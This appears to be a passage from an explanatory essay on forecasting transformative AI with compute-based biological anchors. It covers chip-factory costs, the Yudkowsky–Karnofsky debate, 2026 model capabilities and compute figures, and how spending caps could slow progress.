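Another commenter raised a problem with extending chip trends to the end of the century. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080. More expensive factories also produce more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly stable, but chipmakers have to build a whole factory to get that cost per chip. This is another reason to cap FLOP per dollar in a bound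 for 2100.

### Can compute say when a new method will arrive?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the anchors themselves. He argued that the date of arrival depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires, and that only the first follows a trend that is easy to graph. In passages that Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes, Yudkowsky predicts that an AI built around 2040 would come from "some route that you don't know how to take", which would use computation differently from today's networks.

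Yudkowsky also doubted that the anchors described enough compute. He thought a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

Karnofsky answers that Cotra never assumed developers would use the brute-force approach. Once that approach is affordable, someone will probably use it or find a cheaper one, so the date it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chances of transformative AI in the first few years, when data, testing or regulation might hold developers back, and to understate them later, when researchers would probably have found another approach.

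In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky puts the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Karnofsky reasons that by 2060 there would be enough compute for some extremely large training runs, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky could sympathise with an estimate of 25% by 2060, but not with a lower one.

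Barnett disputed Karnofsky's claim that different versions of the analysis all point to this century. With Cotra's more conservative inputs, rerunning evolution would still take far more compute than is available in 2100. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky attributes most of their disagreements to the brevity of the original argument.

Yudkowsky's expectation about scaling looks wrong so far. GPT-6 Astra used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, and models improved greatly in between, although developers also changed how they train them. Alexander thinks no change of method up to early 2026 was large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky had also argued for dates before 2050 because either deep learning would pay off early or researchers would replace it. Alexander thinks this argument was basically right.

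The possibility of a method that needs less compute weakens an argument for delay more than it weakens Karnofsky's. Karnofsky's date is an upper bound on when AI arrives, so it allows for AI arriving earlier if someone finds such a method. But that discovery would refute a claim that AI can't arrive before a certain year.

### What models already do with less compute

GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, used about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's lowest anchor, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a hundredth. Models trained on this scale already do work that few people would have expected from them in 2020:

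- In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture, said the solution belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs.
- By May 2026, AI systems could often complete very large programming projects if the results were easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. They had more trouble where progress depended on clever ideas instead of many small improvements.

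No known run before September 2026 used more than about 5e26 FLOP, so both results probably took at most a twentieth of the compute in the lifetime anchor.

Alexander compares the horizon lengths in Cotra's anchors with the length of tasks that models can complete. In early 2026, models could complete tasks that take people hours, close to a full day. Those lengths fall within Cotra's medium range, for which the median requirement is 3e34 FLOP. Astra used about 40,000 times less compute than that, even after adjusting for algorithmic progress. The comparison is loose, because Cotra's horizon measures how much data each training signal requires, and a model can learn long tasks from shorter pieces.

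None of these systems has yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so they don't prove that the higher anchors are wrong about transformative AI. But they make it hard to treat the higher figures as minimums. They also count somewhat against the lifetime anchor, since Astra's effective compute is already about 70 times that anchor's median. Hadshar shows how assuming that compute will stay scarce can make a forecast later. Combining the superforecasters' inputs, which soon proved too low, with Cotra's requirements put the median date for transformative AI at about 2090, compared with Cotra's 2050.

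A limit on spending is a better reason to expect slower progress than to rule out a particular kind of AI. By Epoch AI's figures, effective compute has been growing 10.7 times a year. Once the largest run costs 1% of US GDP, physical compute grows about 36% a year on the baseline assumptions. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute then grows about fourfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of 12. Progress could slow further if researchers lack the compute for experiments that improve algorithms. If algorithms improved 1.3 times a year, which is Cotra's rate, a tenfold increase would take four years.
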